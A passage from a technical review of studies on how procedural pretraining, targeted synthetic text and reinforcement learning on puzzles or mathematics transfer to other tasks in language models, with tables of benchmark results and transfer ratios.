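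The researchers also varied the timing, inserting the stack exercises before language training, at three points during it, or after it. The gain was largest when the exercises came first and smaller when they came during language training. Exercises given afterwards brought no benefit at any of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each update changes the weights). At the highest rate, the MuSiQue score fell to 23.6, so the exercises had clearly damaged what the model already knew. At the lowest, it was 37.9, about the same as without the exercises. The benefit of early exercises remained after 2.7 billion tokens of text.

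This result is discouraging for a developer who wants to repair a finished model with abstract drills, because the drills failed at that stage. But it covers only one kind of drill in a very small model, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a model trains using the language it already has.

### Each exercise helps some skills and harms others

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several exercises in networks with only two layers, each of which then trained on one test task. In the recall task, the network was given 30 markers, each followed by a value, and had to give the value for one of them. In reversed addition, the digits run from right to left, so the model can work out each carry before it needs it. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

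| Exercise | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Nested brackets of four types | 98.3% | 52.7% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 62.3% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| A simple cellular automaton | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.1% | 76.9% |
| Attention layers from removing duplicates, MLPs from the automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

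No single exercise improved performance on every task. Training on brackets made recall almost perfect, probably because matching a closing bracket requires finding its partner earlier in the sequence, but it made the network much worse at sorting. The stack exercises hurt sorting even more.

The network in the last row combines the attention layers of one trained network with the MLPs of another. It beat the untrained network on all four tasks, though its lead in reversed addition is well within the variation between runs. This suggests that the exercises left separate, reusable structures in different layers. Interference between layers can hide such a structure. For example, keeping only the attention layers after the stack exercises raised recall from 55% to 99%.

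Jiang and colleagues also tested the approach on real text. After training on 2 to 10 million procedural tokens, models with about 124 million parameters could reach the same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics problems they would otherwise have needed. The exercises that worked best were sorting, removing duplicates and merging two lists. At 1.3 billion parameters, exercises in merging lists lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3.

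It is less clear which layers hold the useful structure. Jiang and colleagues found that MLPs carried more of the benefit for ordinary text, and attention layers carried more for pure code. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, attention layers mattered most for both, and the MLPs hurt performance on web text. These results could both be right, because the exercises were different. If so, the location depends on the exercise, and it would be too simple to say that attention layers carry the general skills.

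### Better starting weights or reusable operations

Abstract training might help only by adjusting the size of the network's weights. A network learns slowly if its random starting weights are too large or too small, and almost any training may bring them to a more suitable size. In that case, the model would not later reuse anything it learned from the exercises.

Researchers can test this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, so any remaining benefit must come from the values alone. A similar control draws new random weights with the same basic statistics. The table shows results from the 2025 study of small networks, which used shuffling, and one from Lee and colleagues, who drew new weights for a 400-million-parameter model. The last column gives the share of the original gain that survived.

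| Task | Ordinary start | Shuffled or redrawn weights | Trained weights | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | 17.2% | 98.9% | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 61.0% | 87.8% | 7% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 72% |
| Next word in children's stories | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.6% | 64% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 17.83 | 17.77 | 16.32 | 4% |

For recall and addition, almost all of the gain depended on the arrangement of the weights, as one would expect if the network had learned an operation. For sorting and the children's stories, most of the gain seems to have come from better-sized weights, though results varied enough between runs that these percentages are rough. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) also found that training on a simple synthetic task gave 65% of the benefit of pretraining on natural language, and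 that the weight statistics from synthetic training alone gave 39%.

The perplexity result seems to favour reusable operations, because redrawn weights kept only 4% of the gain. But Stern and colleagues found a serious problem with the baseline. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then made the starting values 50 times smaller in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. This change alone improved the model trained without grids by 9.0%, and the grids no longer helped when the new values were used.

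The two findings are compatible. Training on the grids did leave a useful arrangement in the weights, but this may mainly have helped the model overcome poor starting values in a different layer, one that the researchers replace after the grid stage. Stern and colleagues didn't search for the best amount of grid data with the new starting values, so a small benefit might remain. Still, a gain that disappears when the baseline has good starting values is weak evidence of transfer, and most of the reported perplexity gains could be of this type.

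The stack results are harder to explain this way, because the gains were specific to chained questions and to stacks. Better-sized weights should help with all kinds of question, and queue exercises should supply them about as well as stack exercises do. On the loop test, the trained weights gave almost perfect accuracy, while shuffled ones kept only part of the gain, especially on long chains. However, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran this control without any language training in between, so it doesn't show that the arrangement of the weights survives billions of tokens of text.

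The most likely explanation is that the model learned an operation that several tasks use, such as finding the earlier item that matches the current one. Different arithmetic operations share parts of a circuit in much the same way. Tasks about stacks and film directors may require quite similar steps, even though their subjects are unrelated.

### Larger models and longer training

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, ran the largest experiments, with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. Their main exercise used strings of brackets in which pairs may overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. They tried it at the three smaller sizes with four mixtures of training data. In 9 of these 12 combinations, it raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points. An opening stage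 of ordinary text made little difference to the score. In one 3-billion-parameter comparison, the model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

The brackets improved the models' retrieval of material from earlier in a text much more reliably than their grammar. The other exercises fit this pattern. Those that require finding a particular earlier symbol helped, but removing duplicates, which only requires knowing whether a symbol has already occurred, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. In Jiang and colleagues' study, however, removing duplicates was one of the best exercises. The amount of training may explain the conflict, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of exercises, while Jiang and colleagues needed about 2 million.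 Jiang and colleagues also found that a model that gets too good at removing duplicates benefits less afterwards.

Stern and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion, partly because they set a harder test. Adding brackets or grids still helped a model with good starting weights when it had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens. When the exercises used computation that could have gone to training on text, they never lowered the loss on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than adding exercises. The same was true of a model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens.

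These results don't contradict the stack experiments, where the loss on text didn't improve either and the benefit appeared only after fine-tuning on chained questions. Stern and colleagues didn't try that fine-tuning. Their results cast some doubt on the gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues report, because that study used only one scheme for setting the starting weights.

Developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times more than the longest run here used. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which starts training with formal logical derivations, also notes that earlier studies were often small. The gains on chained questions come from models with at most 360 million parameters, and the researchers pretrained only one model of that size with the stack exercises. A much larger model may learn from ordinary code and mathematics how to match and retrieve items, so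 the exercises would add little. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested part of this idea at 3 billion parameters by raising the share of mathematics in the training data from 1.3% to 17%, and the gain from the brackets stayed at about 2 points.

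## Synthetic text aimed at one weakness

Exercises with brackets and stacks contain no facts or English. A developer who knows what a model gets wrong can target that weakness more directly by having another language model write examples of the right behaviour to train the model on. The targeted behaviour usually improves, but it is harder to say how far the improvement spreads, partly because many studies measure little besides that behaviour.

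### Repairing gaps in grammar

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and evaluated it on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The model averaged 74.8%, but on nine of the tests it scored below 50%, worse than guessing.

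For each of these nine constructions, the researchers trained a new model from scratch and replaced 1% of the web text with synthetic documents. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the documents in many genres and had to include a sentence with the target construction in each. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. Eight of the nine scores rose, by 12 to 48.5 percentage points.

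Each model trained on the same amount of synthetic text, so the models also serve as controls for one another. The table compares each targeted model with the average of the eight models whose text targeted something else. The sentences illustrating the constructions are not from the test.

| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | No synthetic text | Text for other constructions | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
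| Only the boys who Ann taught have ever complained | The boys who only Ann taught have ever complained | 20.9% | 34.2% | 69.4% |
| Each guest was there eating | There was each guest eating | 23.4% | 13.4% | 51.8% |
| It's himself who Tom blamed | It's himself who blamed Tom | 37.2% | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| You have read which book? | Which have you read book? | 45.3% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| The woman who visited Mark admires herself | The woman who visited Mark admires himself | 49.0% | 48.2% | 46.0% |

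By this comparison, the gain on the first construction is 35 points rather than 48.5. But in all eight successful cases, the targeted model beat all the others, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The original failures therefore came mostly from gaps in the data, which more web text doesn't reliably fill. With 10 billion tokens, GPT-2 Small improved to 57.8% on the first construction but stayed at 36.2% on "It's himself who Tom blamed". Llama-3 70B, which trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, gets 49.6% on that test, compared with 78.9% for the small model trained on targeted data.

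It is less clear that the model learned the grammatical rule. GPT-OSS received a template for each construction, and the test sentences follow the same templates. A model can choose "It's himself who Tom blamed" using only the heuristic that a noun, not a verb, follows "It's himself who". About 30 example sentences were enough to raise this score to 72.3%, which is consistent with learning such a simple pattern. The one construction that didn't improve is harder to solve with such a heuristic, because the name closest to the pronoun is the wrong one. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that this distracting noun may be the problem, but they don't test it.

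The repairs hardly spread to other tests. After training on "only … ever" sentences, the model scored an average of 0.6 points higher than the original model on the other 66 tests, a transfer ratio of about 0.01. Almost all of this gain came from a single neighbouring test, on which scores rose in all nine targeted models. Six of the other tests concern words like "ever" and "any", and the score on one of these was already 99%. Compared with the models that targeted other constructions, the "only … ever" model scored 9 points higher on one of the remaining five tests, about the same on another and 2 to 5 points lower on three. For the "himself" construction, the transfer ratio across the other 66 tests was about 0.03.

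### Facts that work in only one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", a failure known as the reversal curse. Models answer easily when the same sentence is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared these two ways of supplying a fact, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

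One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities. For the first group, the training data always puts the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of …". For the second group, it has sentences in both orders. The test gives a description from the first group and asks for the name, with four options. A model with all the training sentences in its prompt was nearly perfect, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred the wrong names from the second group, because those had followed a description in training.

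Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model a heuristic about which names come at the end of a sentence. This is probably because training on "name, then description" makes the description more probable after the name, but not the reverse. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the description and copy the name beside it.

There was a similar but smaller gap on simple deductions. The test used nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answers. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, but much worse than models that had the statements in the prompt.

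The curse is also weaker when facts support one another. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Fine-tuning alone gave above-chance accuracy on reversals. If a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has a second way to conclude that an eagle is a bird. But when the articles gave only a category's parent category, the model could infer little else about it, even with the articles in the prompt.

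To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model work out consequences of the training data and added them to it. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In a separate prompt, they gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from combining a given document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and in many cases better.

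This added no information about the invented world, but it made explicit what the original sentences only implied. It probably didn't teach the model to reverse facts in general. Because the prompt was for reversals, the enlarged data must have contained many of the tested statements in some form. A developer can therefore fix the problem fairly easily, but has to anticipate how people will use each fact.

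Procedures generalised better than facts in the same study. The researchers invented an operation resembling differentiation, which turns 35^x into x^35, for example, and trained the model on some combinations of expressions but not others. The model did about as well on combinations it hadn't seen as on new examples of those it had. The score measured overlap with the correct text, so partly right answers earned some credit. Still, the result fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents showing a method help with many questions, while documents stating a fact mostly help with that fact.

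### Teaching a model one subject

Developers often use the same approach on a larger scale to teach a model a specialised subject. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company Pleias and several universities, describes a model with 600 million parameters, pretrained entirely on synthetic text that language models had written from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. To adapt the model to telecommunications, the team collected 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles on the subject and 90 million tokens of technical standards for mobile networks. They expanded these into 460 million tokens of synthetic questions and answers, on which they fine-tuned the model.

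Accuracy on TeleQnA, a telecommunications test, rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The score rose from 21.5% to 38.8% on a stricter measure, which breaks the model's answers into individual claims and checks each against the standards. The team attributes the gains mostly to precise knowledge of the field, including what its acronyms mean. All these results are for telecommunications, so they don't give a transfer ratio.

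In a third test, Claude Opus 4.5 graded answers to 50 telecommunications questions on a 100-point scale. The original model averaged 27.8, a version trained only on the Wikipedia material 58.7, and the version that also used the standards 67.8. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without the standards, although they made up almost all of the source text. This may be due to general knowledge of the field, practice at answering this kind of question, or both.

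The same study also tested what the pretrained models knew about subjects outside their source articles. When asked about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not in the source material, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects it had trained on. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were right, down from 82%. According to the paper, a model that reads about one subject doesn't thereby learn about another.

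A fifth of the synthetic question-and-answer examples showed the model refusing, correcting the question or expressing doubt, and this habit did carry over to subjects the model had never seen. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time, though it also knew more of the answers.

### Measuring the spread

In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) measured spread more systematically, using BAGEL-7B, a model that can interpret and generate images. For each question in a test, the model generates similar questions and their answers, then creates matching images. Fine-tuning on this material improved scores on 17 tests by an average of 6.4% of their starting values.

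The researchers then took models trained for one test and tried them on others, in 50 combinations. The average gain was 4.3% on tests from the same domain, such as two sets of questions about photographs, and 0.5% on tests from other domains. Dividing these gains by the 6.4% average gain on the target test gives transfer ratios of about 0.67 and 0.08. The ratios are approximate because the target average covers all 17 tests, while the other two averages cover models trained for 14 of them.

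The gains behind these averages varied widely. On OK-VQA, which asks questions about images that require outside knowledge, targeted training raised accuracy from 37.6% to 54.2%. This relative gain of 44% accounts for 40% of the total across the 17 tests, while the median gain was only 1.8%. OK-VQA accuracy also rose by 10% to 36% after training for each of the other tests the researchers tried. Since training for other tests helped this much, the model may mainly be learning what kind of answer OK-VQA requires.

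Some of the spread within a domain is also less impressive because the tests are so similar. Two of them are the English and Chinese versions of MM-Bench. Training for one version helped with the other as much as training for that other version directly, which is closer to practising on translated duplicates than to learning a new skill.

Training for one benchmark could also lower the score on another. Training for VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, improved its own score by 12.7% but lowered the score on the Chinese MM-Bench by 10.4%, a ratio of about −0.8. Data made for OK-VQA improved the VizWiz score by 16.9%, more than the data made for VizWiz did. A developer who tried only one of these combinations could therefore be misled about how well training transfers.

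Training for mathematics may similarly weaken performance on other tasks. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter models OpenReasoner and OpenThinker improved on their base models by more than 50% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but lost up to 8% on Big-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. If both figures use the same units, the ratio of the change on Big-Bench Extra Hard to the change on AIME is at worst −0.16.

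This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paper gives detailed results for 13 of the 23 tasks, chosen because the researchers' own model had improved on them. On six of the 13, neither mathematics model solved any problem in eight attempts. Some of these failures could be due to formatting, because a simple program extracts the final answer and compares it with the expected text. It is also unclear which OpenReasoner the claim refers to, because the paper cites a project that used reinforcement learning but tests a different model with a similar name. Only the OpenThinker result is clearly about learning from examples.

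The table lists the ratios. The first two rows use percentage points and the next two use relative gains, so the ratios are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Target | Gain on target | Other tests | Gain there | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renduchintala and Bhatia | "only … ever" | +48.5 | 66 other grammar tests | +0.6 | 0.01 |
| Renduchintala and Bhatia | "It's himself who Tom blamed" | +41.7 | 66 other grammar tests | +1.3 | 0.03 |
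| Kaya and colleagues | One image test | +6.4% | Same domain | +4.3% | 0.67 |
| Kaya and colleagues | One image test | +6.4% | Other domains | +0.5% | 0.08 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Competition mathematics | more than 50% | Big-Bench Extra Hard | loss of up to 8% | −0.16 at worst |

The ratio is highest for the broadest targets. An image test with hundreds of varied questions draws on many sub-skills that similar tests also need, while a single grammatical construction has little in common with the other 66. The image model was also fully pretrained, so the extra training may have improved its use of skills it already had.

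### New skills or existing ones

If synthetic data only brings out what a model can already do, a broad gain isn't evidence that a new skill has spread. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a clear case by having base models generate text without a prompt, starting only from the marker that begins a document. They then fine-tuned each model on 5 million tokens of its own text. Nobody filtered the text for correctness or chose its subject, so it could not have brought in knowledge from outside the model.

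Qwen2.5-0.5B nevertheless improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not improve its mathematics or code. Some gains were short-lived. In one setting, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, jumped early in training and then fell back towards its starting level. LLaMA-3.2-1B got no better at mathematics and clearly worse at code, although it improved somewhat on multiple-choice comprehension tests.

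When the researchers divided the text by similarity to GSM8K problems, the less similar part helped Qwen just as much, so resemblance to the test did not explain the gains. The pattern was broadly similar when the prompt included worked examples, which already show the expected format. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to present its answers better.

A stronger teacher was not always better. The Qwen model learned most from its own text, less from Qwen2.5-7B's, and still less from that of Qwen3-8B, which was larger and more capable but had a different training recipe. LLaMA's text was the least useful and often did harm. The researchers suggest that text helps when it reinforces structure already present in the student, but they didn't measure this directly. The ranking applies to unprompted text and may not hold for worked solutions. In Spiesberger and colleagues'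 experiment with murder mysteries, the stronger teacher's students did better.

Training on self-generated text also reduced memorisation. Alemohammad and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and counted how many it completed word for word. After training on its own text, the model completed 34 out of 30,000 passages of ordinary text, down from about 540, and about 1,390 out of 10,000 passages of code, down from about 2,660. Its score on science questions rose by about 2.5 points, so the improvement did not depend on better recall of particular passages.

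Synthetic data can also teach a model facts and skills it did not have before. Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense facts existed only in their synthetic data, and targeted examples took GPT-2 Small from below chance to above it on six of the nine constructions it had been failing. In *It's All Training*, the 600-million-parameter model never called an outside tool, such as a search function, before it trained on synthetic examples of tool calls. Afterwards it scored 53.1% on a standard test of tool calling. Part of that improvement must come from learning the format of a call, and the model may already have been able to understand the requests.

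A useful control for any targeted dataset would be the same model trained on an equal amount of text it generated itself. If both models improve equally on distant tests, the targeting probably contributed little to the gain. None of the studies of spread in this section made this comparison.

### Whether synthetic text strengthens bad heuristics

A model that relies on a faulty heuristic may write examples that follow it, and a model trained on those examples may rely on the heuristic more. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, looked for this effect in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

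When classifying whether a second sentence follows from a first, models often use word overlap as a shortcut and predict that it does if all its words appear in the first. This gives the right answer for "The judge thanked the lawyer and left" and "The judge left", but the wrong one for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test consists of sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts.

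Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write new examples in the style of MultiNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, and then trained other copies of the model on those examples. They expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This pattern appeared clearly in only one of the six models they started from, which had different amounts of previous training on the task. The model that had already trained on the full dataset also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most cases, though, additional human-written data improved HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than synthetic data did.

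The synthetic data rewarded the shortcut only slightly more than the original data did, which helps to explain the weak effect. Complete word overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic examples where the second sentence followed (3.9%, compared with 1.6% in the original data), but it was also about twice as common in the other examples. As a result, when the words overlapped completely, the second sentence followed in about 92% of the synthetic examples, compared with about 90% of the original ones.

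When the researchers selected synthetic examples so that the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the HANS pairs where it gives the wrong answer fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore entrench a heuristic that consistently works on the training examples. A developer could check for this before training by counting how often a known shortcut gives the right answer in the synthetic data. Unknown shortcuts are harder to check for. The experiment covers only one task and one fairly small model.

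More varied synthetic data can also make models less dependent on the quirks of a single dataset. For *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated 685,000 examples of the same task across many subjects and text lengths. A small model trained on these examples did about 7% better on average on unfamiliar tests than one trained on the best alternative dataset, and larger models gained less. Zhang and Pavlick's generator imitated a single dataset, so its examples were much less varied.

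## Reinforcement learning in one domain, tested in others

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and a program that checks the answers, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic text needs a teacher that can write good answers. Developers can therefore generate reinforcement learning material for puzzles, arithmetic or code in almost any quantity. Because the model learns from its own attempts, if training on puzzles makes it better at mathematics, the improvement can't come from facts or habits in a teacher's text.

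### One training step

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, or a close relative of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answer i then gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The training step makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

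Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 of 8 is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns almost nothing from problems beyond its current ability.

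The checker scores only the final answer, so training reinforces whatever gets more answers marked correct. That could be a better method, the model checking its work more carefully, or just putting the answer where the checker expects it.

### Training on each domain and testing on all

To measure transfer, researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different domain, and test every copy on all the domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each copy trained on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will output) and questions about tables. Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training on other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores usually rose only after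 training on the same domain. The pattern was similar at both model sizes.

Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains mostly improved scores on the easier tests, and it helped much less on AIME24, a set of competition problems, than on the standard exercises. Training on difficult mathematics instead of unfiltered mathematics raised the AIME24 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%. A copy of the model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as the specialist, or better.

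*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller grid, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per domain. The logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 types of task. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
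| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Approximate starting score | 40% | 10% | 21% | 2% |

Transfer between domains is very uneven. The transfer ratio from science to mathematics is 20.8/27.3, or about 0.76, but from mathematics to science it is only 0.35. Training on liar-and-truth-teller puzzles improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, while only training on puzzles improved puzzle performance much.

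The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%. With three domains, accuracy on the logic test was 87% when logic came first and science last, 64% in the reverse order, and 95% when the domains were mixed. Adding one domain after another can therefore undo earlier gains, and experiments that train each model on a single domain don't show this.

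### Skills or answer formats

Some of these gains probably don't reflect better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, normally gives four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable answer. Training on mathematics or logic raised the score to about 20%, which is still below chance, so neither result is good evidence of better scientific reasoning.

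The mathematics column has a similar problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 71% on the same 500 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, compared with about 40% in the grid. Prompts and sampling settings differ between the studies. Yang and colleagues' mathematics model scored 82.8% in a separate test after training, compared with 66.3% in the training log, so the log seems to understate ability generally. Still, if the base model can reach 71% with a suitable prompt, much of the gain of 18 to 26 points in the grid may come from learning to answer in the right way.

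In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. The table shows the changes in average scores, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not reliably with code. Training on two sets of puzzles together raised code scores by 3.9 points, but training on the puzzles about liars and truth-tellers alone lowered the average code score by 11 points.

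The large apparent gain on puzzles from code training comes entirely from one of the two puzzle tests, where the base model scored 0.3% and the code-trained model 31.2%. An instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already learned to follow requests, scored 31.5% on that test before any code training. On the other puzzle test, code training lowered the score from 17.9% to 13.9%.

The instruction-tuned version is therefore a better starting point for measuring transfer. After training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, it solved 99% of them, up from 10%. Its score on the 500 mathematics problems rose from 69.0% to 73.2%, a transfer ratio of only about 0.05. It got worse at programming (from 82.9% to 74.4% on HumanEval) and at the other kind of logic puzzle (from 31.5% to 17.9%). The drop on the other logic puzzles is surprising if training strengthens a general ability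 to reason logically.

The prompt can affect scores more than any of this. When Li and colleagues tested the same trained model with Qwen's usual prompt instead of the one used in training, its mathematics score fell from 73.2% to 1.8%. If a comparison changes both the training and the prompt, the prompt alone could easily produce what looks like a large transfer effect, positive or negative, without any difference in skill.

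Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems at a time, using *Reasoning Gym*, a collection of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it to 52.9%. Training on algorithmic tasks also raised the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Most of the other combinations they tested also brought gains, such as 16.6 points in arithmetic after training on algebra, but a few made almost no difference or lowered scores slightly. Training on either algebra or games lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, by about 2 points.

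Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach the model to satisfy several constraints at once, which also helps in algebra. But the model barely learned to play. On a game it had not trained on, its score rose from 0% to 3.3%, or fewer than two problems in a set of 50. A skill that helped so little with another game seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the algebra score. The model may instead have learned to write out its working for longer, or to finish with an answer that the checking program can read. The reported scores exclude the small reward for correct formatting, but formatting can still affect them because the program has to find an answer before marking it.

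### What pretraining had already supplied

Cheng et al. and Yang et al. explain their grids in much the same way. The models saw a great deal of mathematics and code and some science in pretraining, so training on almost anything can draw those skills out. Logic puzzles and questions about program output are rarer in pretraining data, so the model has to practise them directly.

Results on meaningless rewards support the first half of this. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which models improved at mathematics when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, or when training used a single problem. A random reward contains no information about how to solve the problems, so these models must already have had the skill. The effect is strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Reasoning Gym's results fit this pattern. After the same kind of practice in algebra, arithmetic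 and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, a standard test, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1.

The second half of the explanation is less certain because neither study measured how much logic or mathematics the pretraining data contained. Puzzles also have unusual answer formats, such as a list of the islanders who lie, that practice in mathematics doesn't teach. This alone could make skills seem to transfer poorly to puzzles. A useful test would be to teach every copy all the answer formats before building the grid.

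If elicitation is the main cause, the large transfer ratios in mathematics are weak evidence about domains that pretraining covered badly. A company's own accounting procedures are probably more like the puzzles than like school algebra, so a model would need to be trained on them directly.

### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

The most striking case of transfer involves much harder mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on only four kinds of puzzle. In one, the model must connect islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The model solved none of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model. They then trained one copy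 with standard reinforcement learning and another with an added bonus for novelty.

Neither stage contained any mathematics problems. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, each attempted 32 times. A small classifier labelled each part of the models' solutions with categories such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking.

| | Before | Imitation | Standard reinforcement learning | With novelty bonus |
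|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 16% | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| AIME 2025, pass@32 | 34.0% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 9.4% | 27.0% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Hypotheses per OlymMATH-Hard solution | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtracks per solution | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest run of setting up, calculating and checking | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

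Imitating puzzle solutions gave the model new habits. It had almost never checked its work in mathematics, but now did so four times per solution. Standard reinforcement learning then raised this to 5.6 times per solution and doubled the length of the longest run of direct work, but the model proposed 70% fewer hypotheses and backtracked 80% less often. The first approach often fails on a hard mathematics problem, but Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that it usually worked on puzzles as the model got better at them, so alternatives rarely earned extra reward.

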